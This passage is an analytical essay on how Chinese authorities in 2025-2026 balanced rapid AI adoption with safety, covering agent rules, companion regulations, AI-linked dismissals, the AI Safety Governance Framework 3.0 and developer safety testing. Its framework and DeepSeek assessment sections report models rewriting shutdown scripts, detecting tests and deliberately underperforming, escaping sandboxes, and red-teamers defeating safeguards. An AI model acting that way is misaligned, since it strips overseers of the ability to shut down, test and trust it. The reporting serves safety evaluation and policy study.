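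Later measures combine the same two aims. In June the authorities issued the first national standard for connecting agents, which gives each one a "digital ID card". According to Cao's *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (2026), the standard is meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents. September's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 also covers agents, a step welcomed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). On 4 November, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a voluntary pact. Its eight commitments include stronger security defences and user protection, but also faster deployment in manufacturing and commerce, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

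These measures may well make agents safer, but there is little sign that they have reduced the use of agents. The Chongqing Municipal Government kept the 90 percent target in its AI plan of 31 July, months after the OpenClaw warnings.

### Companions: from encouragement to rules

The State Council was unusually supportive of AI companions in its AI Plus initiative. It wanted faster development of companionship apps and new forms of "emotional consumption". It also wanted to make full use of AI in "weaving interpersonal relationships", providing comfort, and caring for children, disabled people and older people. Those passages contain no warning about dependence.

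Four months later, on 27 December 2025, the CAC published draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered this a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation beyond the control of online content. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20 percent said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. The survey gave officials some evidence of a problem, though it recorded preferences and did not measure harm.

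The final rules came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. They put several duties on providers:

- Providers must not encourage addictive use, and must remind users after more than two hours of continuous use.
- When a user shows signs of dependence, a pop-up must intervene.
- Providers must detect emotional distress and have a way to respond in a crisis.
- Users may copy or delete their chat histories, and companies need consent to pass these on, unless the law requires otherwise.
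- Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or virtual partners at all, and need a parent's or guardian's consent to offer children under 14 any other human-like service.

Zhang Jiyu of Renmin University suggested to Xinhua that the response to a crisis should depend on the level of risk, with a supportive reply when the risk is ordinary and an alert to a contact chosen in advance when it is serious. This requires software that can distinguish a crisis from ordinary distress. Software that is too sensitive would report private conversations to relatives needlessly, while software that is not sensitive enough would miss the people the duty is meant to protect.

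### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The largest known change narrows the range of services the rules cover. The CAC's draft applied to any product that imitated human personality, thinking and communication and engaged in "emotional interaction". Carnegie pointed out in February that this might mean only companion apps or virtually every chatbot, since almost any chatbot can sound sympathetic. The final text, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, requires the emotional interaction to be "continuous" and excludes customer service, work assistance, education and research. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists companions, emotional care and virtual relationships as the services still covered.

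The narrower scope makes the rules easier to apply and keeps them from covering most of the business uses that AI Plus promotes. It also makes them less protective, because people can become attached to a general assistant or a tutor. A teenager who confides in a homework helper every evening is in much the same position as one who talks to a virtual friend. Whether the rules protect that teenager depends on whether officials judge a product by its purpose or by how people use it.

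The CAC drafted the rules alone but issued them jointly with the NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator. The economic agencies also joined the CAC between the draft and final versions of the 2023 rules on generative AI, and the scope of those rules narrowed too. The two cases begin to suggest a pattern, but the negotiations are private, and a regulator might have narrowed such a vague definition without any pressure.

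The draft's duties on dependence seem to have survived more fully than its scope. According to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, the draft already contained the two-hour reminder, the pop-up for signs of dependence, and a duty to intervene when users were at risk of self-harm or suicide. It relied on the existing system of algorithm filing, inspection and suspension for enforcement, and encouraged regulatory sandboxes, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

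Legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, writing in the journal of Sun Yat-sen University, support companion services as part of AI Plus but think the final rules define key concepts poorly and leave it unclear which companies must comply. They also think the rules use too simple a standard to identify vulnerable people. They would take a user's mental condition into account and require a risk assessment in advance.

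Enforcing the ban for minors will be difficult because it depends on providers being able to identify them. According to a commentary on the state-run site Huanqiu, the youth modes of existing apps were often a formality, with no compulsory identity check, so teenagers could easily get around them.

### The companion features that companies withdrew

Shortly before the rules took effect, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's main chatbots, announced that they would shut down their custom "agents" on 15 July. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) described these agents as human-like, and *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) described them as created by users. They were characters to talk to and had little in common with OpenClaw, which is also called an agent. Xinhua reported that Tencent's Yuanbao was also suspending its agent features.

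Some users objected that they were losing a longtime companion. Doubao gave users until 15 October to export their conversations, after which it would permanently delete the data, according to Ma and Zhang (2026) in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*.

This is the clearest withdrawal of a product in any of these cases. The timing makes the rules the most likely cause, but probably not the only one. Doubao gave "product adjustment" as its reason, and Liu Dingding, an industry observer, told Ma and Zhang that the companies might also be cutting investment in features that earned little. Companies give up unprofitable features easily, so the closures are weaker evidence of sacrifice than they look. Xinhua's report also doesn't suggest that officials ordered the closures. Under the rules, a company that meets the duties can keep offering companions to adults.

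The State Council had promoted the use of AI companions, and the CAC led the effort to restrain it. The rules took effect 200 days after the draft, which is quick for a regulation of this scope, and companies had 96 of those days to prepare. The rules slowed at least one kind of adoption, because popular features disappeared, but the assistants that had contained those features kept running.

### Dismissals that employers blamed on AI

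The State Council addressed AI's threat to employment in one sentence of AI Plus. To "mitigate employment impacts", it called for using AI to help assess risks to jobs and for directing innovation resources to where they would create many jobs. The plan also favours agents for jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, where they would displace the fewest willing workers, but the passage places no restrictions on employers.

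Courts and arbitrators have since applied ordinary labour law to dismissals that employers attribute to AI. ChinaFile describes a Hangzhou case involving a man who supervised quality control for a large language model. After a system upgrade, his employer argued that AI could do much of his work, offered him a post at lower pay, and dismissed him when he refused it. The court found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation.

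Chinese employers may sometimes end a contract because of a "major change in objective circumstances". In a Beijing case, a company argued that replacing a worker with AI was such a change. The arbitration commission disagreed, reasoning that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an unforeseeable external shock.

The reasoning behind the awards matters more than the individual awards, because most companies that replace staff with AI do so by choice. Lawyers who advise Chinese firms told a ChinaFile contributor that they now believe employers should consider reassignment, retraining and extra compensation before dismissing anyone. Those steps would make replacing staff slower and more expensive.

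But neither decision prevents a company from adopting AI. An employer can still automate a task, move its staff to other work and leave posts empty when people retire. It can also hire fewer graduates, whom the rulings don't protect because they have no contract yet. ChinaFile's contributor thinks AI is putting the most pressure on entry-level office jobs, in a youth labour market that is already weak, so the rulings give the least help to the people AI may threaten most. Two decisions are also too few to predict how other tribunals will rule.

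National policy in 2026 has added more support for workers than protection for their jobs. In the agent opinions, the three agencies call for agents that help people find work, train for it, and deal with social insurance, labour disputes and unpaid wages. They don't ask employers to assess how an agent would affect staff before installing it. Scholars have proposed such assessments, with reports on the likely effect on jobs, consultation with unions and retraining plans. Some economists would also tie tax incentives for AI to obligations to protect employment, but neither proposal is policy.

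Local subsidies, by contrast, can encourage companies to employ fewer people. Longgang's vouchers would pay companies to acquire "digital employees", and its support for one-person companies favours businesses that need hardly any staff. Supporting one-person companies need not reduce employment, since a founder who hires nobody still creates one job and doesn't directly displace anyone. But a company could in principle receive public money for acquiring a digital employee in one city, while in another it would have to compensate the worker whom the digital employee replaced.

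In employment, the State Council and the districts promoted the use of AI, while a court and an arbitration commission restrained it. The court and the commission acted only after the workers had lost their jobs and brought claims. There is no evidence so far that their decisions slowed the use of AI, although they may have changed how employers introduce it.

### Safety, social order or maintenance

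These measures can all be read as repairs that let adoption continue. Statements by officials and experts support this reading. The CAC official wanted development and security to reinforce each other. Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing, told Xinhua that the companion rules would help the industry upgrade and would direct resources towards more valuable applications. In most cases there was also an approved substitute: a government version of OpenClaw, an assistant without a personality, or a new post for the worker whose task had gone.

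The measures are still safety regulation even though they let the use of AI continue, just as rules on car brakes let people keep driving. It is more useful to ask whether officials will give up a use of AI when no fix is available. The ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors is the one clear example here, because it leaves the industry no safer version to sell to them. AI Plus had praised AI's role in personal relationships without excluding minors, and eight months later the authorities excluded them from its most intimate forms.

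The Chinese rules combine a safety aim, protecting children, with an aim of social order. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compared the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. In Xin's account, the American states let adults decide how close they want to get to a machine and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. China also treats the relationship itself as a matter for society and wants designers to build approved values into it, which is why its rules go further. The two American states had already legislated on companions, which qualifies Stanciuc's description of the Chinese rules as the world's first such framework.

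OpenClaw is a simpler case. It posed a real technical danger, which the authorities described accurately. They acted most firmly to protect security in the state's own offices, and gave the public advice. The employment decisions concern fairness under a contract and, as ChinaFile's contributor argues, the social stability on which the Party's legitimacy partly depends. They have little to do with AI safety in any sense.

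Chinese authorities do restrain popular uses of AI, sometimes quickly, so safety does not always give way to AI Plus. But the restraints mostly concern how people use existing products. In the agent opinions, the agencies mention automated attacks and loss of control, but they only call for research, better monitoring and stronger management, and they set no limit on how capable an agent may become.

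The differences in speed partly reflect legal form. A bank can ban a program overnight, while a regulation needs a draft, comments and time to comply. Speed also varied with who was at risk. The state's networks were protected within days and children within months, but the quality-control supervisor in Hangzhou was protected only after he lost his job.

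## The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 and the practice of Chinese developers

The limits on agents and companions covered products that people already used. Chinese authorities address more severe dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has issued in a new version every September since 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses models that resist being switched off, agents that launch cyberattacks without instruction, and AI that improves itself. It is the best documentary evidence of official Chinese concern about such risks. But it is not legally binding on developers, so their voluntary practices matter as much as the text.

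### The framework's authors and legal status

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC guided the drafting, and its data and technology centre took part along with a state institute for cyberspace studies, other research bodies and companies. The regulator therefore supports the framework, although it did not issue it as a rule.

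The document includes a full English version. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, considers it "clearly aimed for Western audiences". That is probably right, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) also had an English text. The translation is therefore poor evidence that the committee wrote its warnings for the talks between Xi and Trump later that month.

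In the state television broadcast *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called the framework guidance rather than compulsory law. Wen also called it a "ruler" that regulators can use when supervising companies, and expects companies that follow it to gain their users' trust.

The framework could become stricter through technical standards. TC260, the committee that wrote the test requirements behind the filing system, could turn parts of the framework into similar tests. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research institute, chairs the committee's new working group on AI safety. Its vice-chairs come from bodies including CNCERT, CAICT and a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according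 to Concordia AI. TC260's priorities for the year included risk grading, agent safety and guardrails, which are filters and other controls around a model. Developers can ignore such standards without breaking a rule until the CAC makes them a condition of approval.

Officials also admit that they cannot yet check everything they recommend. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) also reports a more confident remark from Li Yangchun, of the cyberspace institute, who described a system in which companies test themselves, outsiders verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang's remark suggests that much of this system has yet to be built.

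### Five principles and three classes of risk

TC260 sets out five principles:

- Officials should tolerate new technology and allow for mistakes in regulatory sandboxes, but hold a safety "bottom line".
- They should grade risks, match their response to the grade, and adjust both as the technology changes.
- Technical safeguards and good management should work together, with separate responsibilities for those who develop a model, those who offer it as a service and those who use it.
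- Countries should cooperate on governance, with the new World AI Cooperation Organization as one of the main platforms.
- Developers and officials should prevent loss of control, and AI should always remain under human control.

The committee sorts the risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from defects in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people misuse a system or when it fails in use. Derivative risks are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and the committee includes the possible loss of human control over AI in this class.

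The framework's list of inherent risks again reflects the breadth of *anquan*. It includes hallucinations and biased data, but also "individual countries" that cut off China's supply of chips and software through export controls. A broken supply chain is a real problem for a Chinese company, though few English speakers would call it an AI safety risk. The committee also compares closed and open-weight models. Outsiders have difficulty auditing a closed model's safety mechanisms. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so users can strip out its safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy.

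A system's risk grade depends on where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The same model would rank higher when it directs a power grid than when it recommends restaurants. Counting intelligence as a separate factor lets officials identify a model that is dangerous before anyone deploys it, such as one that could design a pathogen, provided they can measure the relevant abilities. Grading by use alone would miss such a model.

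Agents receive the most new attention. TC260 had already published a 90-page research report on them, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In version 3.0 the committee gives them a nine-page appendix on risk management, three times as long as the one on grading. It describes four ways in which an agent can go wrong:

- It may have too many permissions, or an attacker may steal its credentials.
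- It may misunderstand its goal, or somebody may redirect it while it plans.
- It may call on a tool or extension that an attacker has tampered with.
- Its memory may become inaccurate, or an attacker may corrupt or steal it, which can lead to wrong decisions or leaks of sensitive data.

These dangers made OpenClaw so risky. The framework has a separate section on robots, where a fault in one machine can spread through a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles. Wen sees both additions as a structural change in Chinese governance, because an agent's actions on a network can now cause physical harm.

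### Loss of control and self-improving AI

The committee had written about loss of control since the first version of the framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted in 2024 that this version gave "substantial treatment" to frontier risks. Later versions described loss of control as a nearer danger, a change that The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) shows between the first two versions.

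| Version | Main changes | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Risks inherent in AI and risks from its use | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | Derivative risks, such as effects on jobs; safety guidelines for each stage of a system's life; a principle on preventing loss of control | The same could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence |
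| 3.0 (September 2026) | Separate treatment of agents and robots | AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency; some models have resisted shutdown or deceived testers |

In 2024 TC260 wrote only that it could not rule out the danger. By 2026 it thought that AI had already begun to optimise and recursively improve itself, meaning that AI helps to build better AI, which can then help to build the next generation faster. TC260 calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. That is a mild response to such a serious question, but few governments have raised it so plainly in an official document.

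The committee also gives examples, which it attributes to industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the script that would have shut them down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Models have also broken out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The committee names no company, but the last example closely resembles an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

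In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) already saw growing concern in version 2.0 about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose commentary appeared on the CAC's website, called version 2.0 a "major leap" in governance logic, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

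The framework's dates matter for the claim that China overtook the West in its attention to safety. Version 1.0 appeared four months before Trump returned to office, so the committee took up loss of control before Washington dropped it. Version 2.0, published three weeks after the AI Plus plan, strengthened the warnings, and version 3.0 strengthened them further.

The framework is limited evidence of how the government as a whole views AI safety, for two reasons. First, some of the official alarm concerns foreign attackers, which does not imply a wish to restrain Chinese AI. The day before version 3.0 came out, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Second, regulators' daily work is still mostly about content. People whom the Asia Society met around the 2026 World AI Conference said the authorities remained focused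 on information security and politically sensitive output more than on catastrophic misuse or AI escaping human control.

### Equal weight and a "first priority"

In the opening sentence of the section on principles, TC260 calls for giving equal weight to development and safety (发展和安全并重), makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and takes preventing safety risks as the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点). It also calls for active research into shared rules for catastrophic risks.

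State media favoured the phrase about equal weight. CNR used it in the original headline and throughout the article, but left out the "first priority". The committee had already put innovation first in version 1.0, alongside the same promise of equal weight. Version 1.0 came out almost a year before AI Plus, so the plan cannot be the reason for the ranking.

The two phrases conflict if read literally, since neither of two equal aims can come first. But *yaowu* (要务) means an important task, and the sentence may be about where officials should put most of their effort rather than which aim prevails when the two conflict. Similarly, a hospital's first task is to treat patients, but it still cancels an operation if the instruments are not sterile.

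The first of the five principles supports this reading. Under it, officials should generally tolerate new uses of AI, but act promptly against risks to the public's rights, national security or human survival. Growth would then have priority until a risk crosses the bottom line, after which safety would. This policy is coherent, and a government could sincerely hold it.

It is hard to tell from the principles which risks are acceptable. A developer might find, for example, that its new model rewrites its shutdown script in one test out of eight. An official who takes "equal weight" seriously would compare the danger with the benefits of release. Another could treat the behaviour as the kind of mistake that sandboxes are meant to allow, and a third could call it a threat to human control that nobody may tolerate. The principles could support all three responses, and they contain no figure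 that would decide between them.

The second principle leans towards growth because it presents timely risk prevention as a way to better support innovation. CAICT takes the same view in its January 2026 safety governance report, which starts from AI Plus and describes a "safety core" inside a "development flywheel". This is a good argument for fixing faults, but it gives a regulator much less reason to stop a profitable product that nobody can fix. To stop such a product, the regulator would have to rely on the bottom line. The principle's wording fits the mild sense of "development-first", but it doesn't settle what would happen if development and safety conflicted directly over a frontier model.

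### What developers publish

The framework is voluntary, so developers' conduct is the best test of its influence so far. In its 2026 report on AI safety in China, Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading developers had published safety evaluation results with any release in the past year. Thorbecke (2026) cites this finding in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* and urges Beijing to demand more of its own industry before it tries to set global rules.

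This result looks much better than SemiAnalysis's finding that 3.6 percent of Chinese releases had published results. The two differ mostly because Concordia AI counted developers over one year and gave credit for a single publication, whereas SemiAnalysis counted releases. If a developer released 40 models in a year and published results for one, Concordia AI would give it credit, but SemiAnalysis would count 39 releases without results.

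Both counts can mislead. SemiAnalysis included every release since 2021, when models were weaker and few people expected such tests, and a rate per release gives a minor variant as much weight as a flagship. Concordia AI's count does not distinguish between a company that publishes once and one that publishes every time. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases, according to China Economic Review. That implies another 13 had some safety disclosure but no result that the researchers could match to the model. Neither group could count private tests.

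Timing also matters, especially for open-weight models, and few of the releases SemiAnalysis reviewed had results out by launch. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own online service can add a filter or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has already published.

Work on AI safety in China appears to be increasing. The number of Chinese papers on frontier safety published each month rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, recorded a staged release of Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 in September 2026, a new safety department at ByteDance, and steps by Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, to curb its model's use in cyberattacks. A staged release delays wider use, though a company may also have commercial reasons for one. Stock market listings have provided another source of information, since Z.ai and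 MiniMax had to describe their risks to investors, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* noted.

Results have lagged behind these efforts. Concordia AI, which monitors leading models with its own tests, reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but progress on preventing loss of control had stalled. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

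One explanation from the Asia Society's contacts was that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. If so, the rules largely determine what they test, and the filing tests are mostly about content. Some contacts also said that American limits on computing power left developers with less capacity for testing. A chip shortage could explain why a company runs fewer tests, but it hardly explains why the company doesn't publish the results.

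### Voluntary commitments and the Shanghai framework

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, which has close ties to CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers. The China Media Project, which quotes Singer, welcomed the prospect but warned that the Party's political goals for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists.

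The commitments included a promise of openness, but they clearly did not make it normal to publish safety results. Eighteen months after the signing, half of the ten developers that Concordia AI examined had published no safety results with a release in the previous year. Some of the ten may not have signed, and a company could have kept its other promises in private.

CAICT has tried to encourage disclosure by offering recognition. In 2026 it invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI. Developers can advertise the certificates, but those that expect to do badly can choose not to register.

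The Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025, when it published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI. The framework proposes two risk thresholds. A model below the "yellow line" may go into routine use under continued monitoring. A model between the yellow and "red" lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and if a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend deployment or further development. The laboratory then tested leading models and found none beyond a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that models had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

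These thresholds set a point at which development has to stop, which the official principles do not. Zhou and several colleagues have also proposed the "AI-45° Law", under which a model's safety should improve as fast as its abilities, which would appear on a graph as a line at 45 degrees. This puts "equal weight" in a form that someone could in principle measure. Zhou now leads the safety group at TC260, so these ideas could become part of national standards, but for now other developers are free to ignore them.

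### The tests of DeepSeek's model

DeepSeek used to be a leading example of private testing. In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post* cited an unnamed source who said that the company tested its models for severe risks, such as self-replication and cyberattacks, but did not publish the results. But on 26 November 2026 Concordia AI published a severe-risk assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned.

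Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI ran standard benchmarks and tried to defeat the model's safeguards. It tested the model with and without added guardrails, and compared it with an earlier DeepSeek version, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

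DeepSeek's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people with practical laboratory problems. It had only a limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act secretly over long periods.

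The results on control were less reassuring. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Two months earlier, TC260 had said that industry reports attributed this behaviour to "individual models". Concordia AI found that the model often recognised this kind of benchmark as a test, so the percentages may be different when it believes the situation is real.

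Concordia AI also got past many of the model's safeguards by repeatedly adapting its attacks to the model's replies, which lowered safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk. Guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. That is a substantial benefit for people who use a protected online service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the guardrails.

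The assessment has some features of a good independent audit. Concordia AI chose and ran the tests, agreed on its fee beforehand and gave DeepSeek no power to change or veto the findings. It also published results that embarrass its client. But DeepSeek paid for the work, and Concordia AI offers consulting to companies, so it has some interest in keeping developers willing to hire it. The testers had access to the model only through its programming interface and did not examine its internal workings.

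If "0813" is the model's date, as is usual in DeepSeek's version numbers, the results came out 15 weeks after the model. That was too late to inform the decision to release it, though the results can still help users and improve the next version. Publishing the assessment is still a marked change for a company that had kept its severe-risk tests private. DeepSeek's researchers appear to share some of the concern. Thorbecke reports that a recent paper, co-written by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy".

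### How American developers compare

The broadest comparison in 2026 is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the top three places. Anthropic had the best overall grade and led in five of the six areas, helped by its relatively strong transparency and established safety framework. OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of evaluations.

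The institute grades companies rather than counting publications. It uses an American school scale, from 4.3 points for an A+ to zero for an F. It also sends companies a survey, which includes 16 questions on whistleblower protection, six on outside testing before release, three on the use of models inside the company and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. The grades therefore reflect judgements about quality, and a company that answers fully may get a higher grade than one that does similar work but says little.

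Nobody can convert such a grade into a rate like SemiAnalysis's 3.6 percent, and SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the leading American developers are more open about safety than most of their Chinese rivals, but this does not mean that their models are safer in use. For example, OpenAI scored best on risk assessment in the same month that its agent broke into Hugging Face.

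Concordia AI's assessment is closer to a direct comparison because it ran the same tests on one American and three Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek's dangerous abilities lag behind those of the best models, which suggests one reason why Chinese developers may have felt less urgency. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the type of risk Americans were debating, and said its makers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks".

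An incident in August had already weakened that argument. Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times, so at least one Chinese model was capable enough to get around its controls. Concordia AI also warns that weaker dangerous abilities do not necessarily make a model safer to release. A less capable model with open weights and easily removed safeguards may help an attacker more than a stronger one that its developer can monitor and shut off.

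## How Chinese officials reconcile fast adoption with safety

Chinese leaders usually say that growth and safety need not conflict as long as the state manages them together, which they call "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). A related formula gives the two "equal weight", although the AI Safety Governance Framework also calls innovation the "first priority". The framework does not settle what officials should do when the two conflict.

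The doctrine of pursuing both development and security has spread from speeches into law. In *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (2026), Zou Xuegeng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, traces it from the rules on deepfakes and generative AI to the revised Cybersecurity Law and the guidance that the Supreme People's Court gave judges in September 2026. Zou argues that a state concerned only with development would leave people exposed to faked faces and voices, while one concerned only with security would make even a customer-service bot hard to launch. That is true, but hardly anyone defends either extreme, and the doctrine doesn't specify where between them a government should settle. Leaders explain more of the reasoning in their speeches.

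### Speeches from Davos to Shanghai

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety measures to a car's brakes at Davos on 21 January 2025. Cao (2025) reported in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* that Ding was answering questions from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. Ding said that a driver on an expressway would not feel safe pressing the gas pedal without being sure the brake worked, according to the official record, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025).

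Tse cites the remark as a sign of concern for safety, but it was also a reassurance. Ding added that China already had "robust regulatory systems" and was confident of managing AI well. If he is right, China already has the brakes it needs to accelerate. Ding said China would avoid "excessive international competition" and that a disorderly race would become a "gray rhino", a large, obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted the United Nations to take the central role, and cited its work on nuclear safety and biosecurity.

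Xi gave more weight to catching up when he chaired the Politburo's study session on AI that April. He told officials to "face up to gaps, redouble efforts", in the Marxism Research Network's translation. He also told them to promote innovation, industry and applications, improve regulation, and "firmly grasp the initiative" in both the development and the governance of AI. On this view, countries compete over rules as well as chips. When State Security Minister Chen Yixin quoted the instruction 17 months later, he left out the words about gaps. He may have done so because Chinese models had since come closer to American ones, or only to shorten the quotation.

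In July 2025, China presented its doctrine of balancing AI development and security to other countries. Li Qiang told the World AI Conference that the world urgently needed a consensus on this balance, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). The shared safety-testing platforms in the Global AI Governance Action Plan fit Ding's comparison of safety to brakes, since countries would in effect build the brakes together.

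Xi's keynote at the next year's conference, on 17 July 2026, is the most authoritative statement of the doctrine so far. In the official English text, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he said he wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability". He made four "observations", with innovation first and security second. Under security, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Beijing usually describes American technology controls.

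The English translation again changes the emphasis, giving foreign readers a stronger commitment to safety than Chinese readers got. In the Chinese text, Xi says that China always gives development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重). In the English version, he says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

Near the end of the speech, Xi said that as AI advances faster, regulators must judge more precisely how far to intervene and more promptly improve measures against loss of control (失控). Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's collection of reactions to the speech, calls this his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. In January, Xi had raised loss of control at a Politburo session about future technologies in general. Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals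 match human intentions, because Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control, cybersecurity and reliance on domestic technology.

Ding compared safeguards to the brakes a driver needs in order to go fast, and Xi compared them to the firmer grip a rider needs because the horse is already fast. Both comparisons assume that China will move fast, and neither man said that it should slow down if its safeguards fell behind.

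### The World AI Cooperation Organization

*Balancing capability and responsibility* (Huang and Wang, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai the day before Xi's speech. Xi called WAICO an answer to the Global South (the world's developing countries). He also promised 5,000 training places over five years, application centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

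These promises mostly concern spreading AI abroad, much as AI Plus spreads it at home. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, sees WAICO as a way to compete with the United States over governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. Schaefer notes that China's earlier organisations for governing technology had little success, and wants to see a broader range of members before calling this one different.

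### Chen Yixin's six classes of risk

Chen's essay, published on 13 September 2026 in a CAC magazine, begins with the benefits of AI. In David Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". He then describes six classes of risk, which the Chinese financial website 金融界 reproduced in *中国国家安全部部长* (2026).

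| Class, in Chen's order | What worries him | Main source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" |
| Cyberattacks | Models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which make attacks cheaper and easier | Some countries and organisations |
| Espionage and leaks | AI-assisted spying; sensitive data entered into foreign services; flaws in OpenClaw | Foreign agencies, careless users and weak software |
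| Technological monopoly | Export controls, closed models and control of industry standards | Countries with a lead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability and outdated law | The technology and gaps in regulation |
| Military affairs | AI that identifies targets and supports decisions, as in the war with Iran | Armed forces that gain an advantage |

Of the six classes of risk, only the one on social governance is mainly about faults in AI that China itself uses. Slower adoption at home would do little to reduce most of the others, and the obvious remedy for a foreign lead is more Chinese AI. The list does not include loss of control. A minister in charge of counter-espionage would probably put political enemies first whatever the rest of the government thought, so the order reflects his ministry's concerns more than those of the government as a whole.

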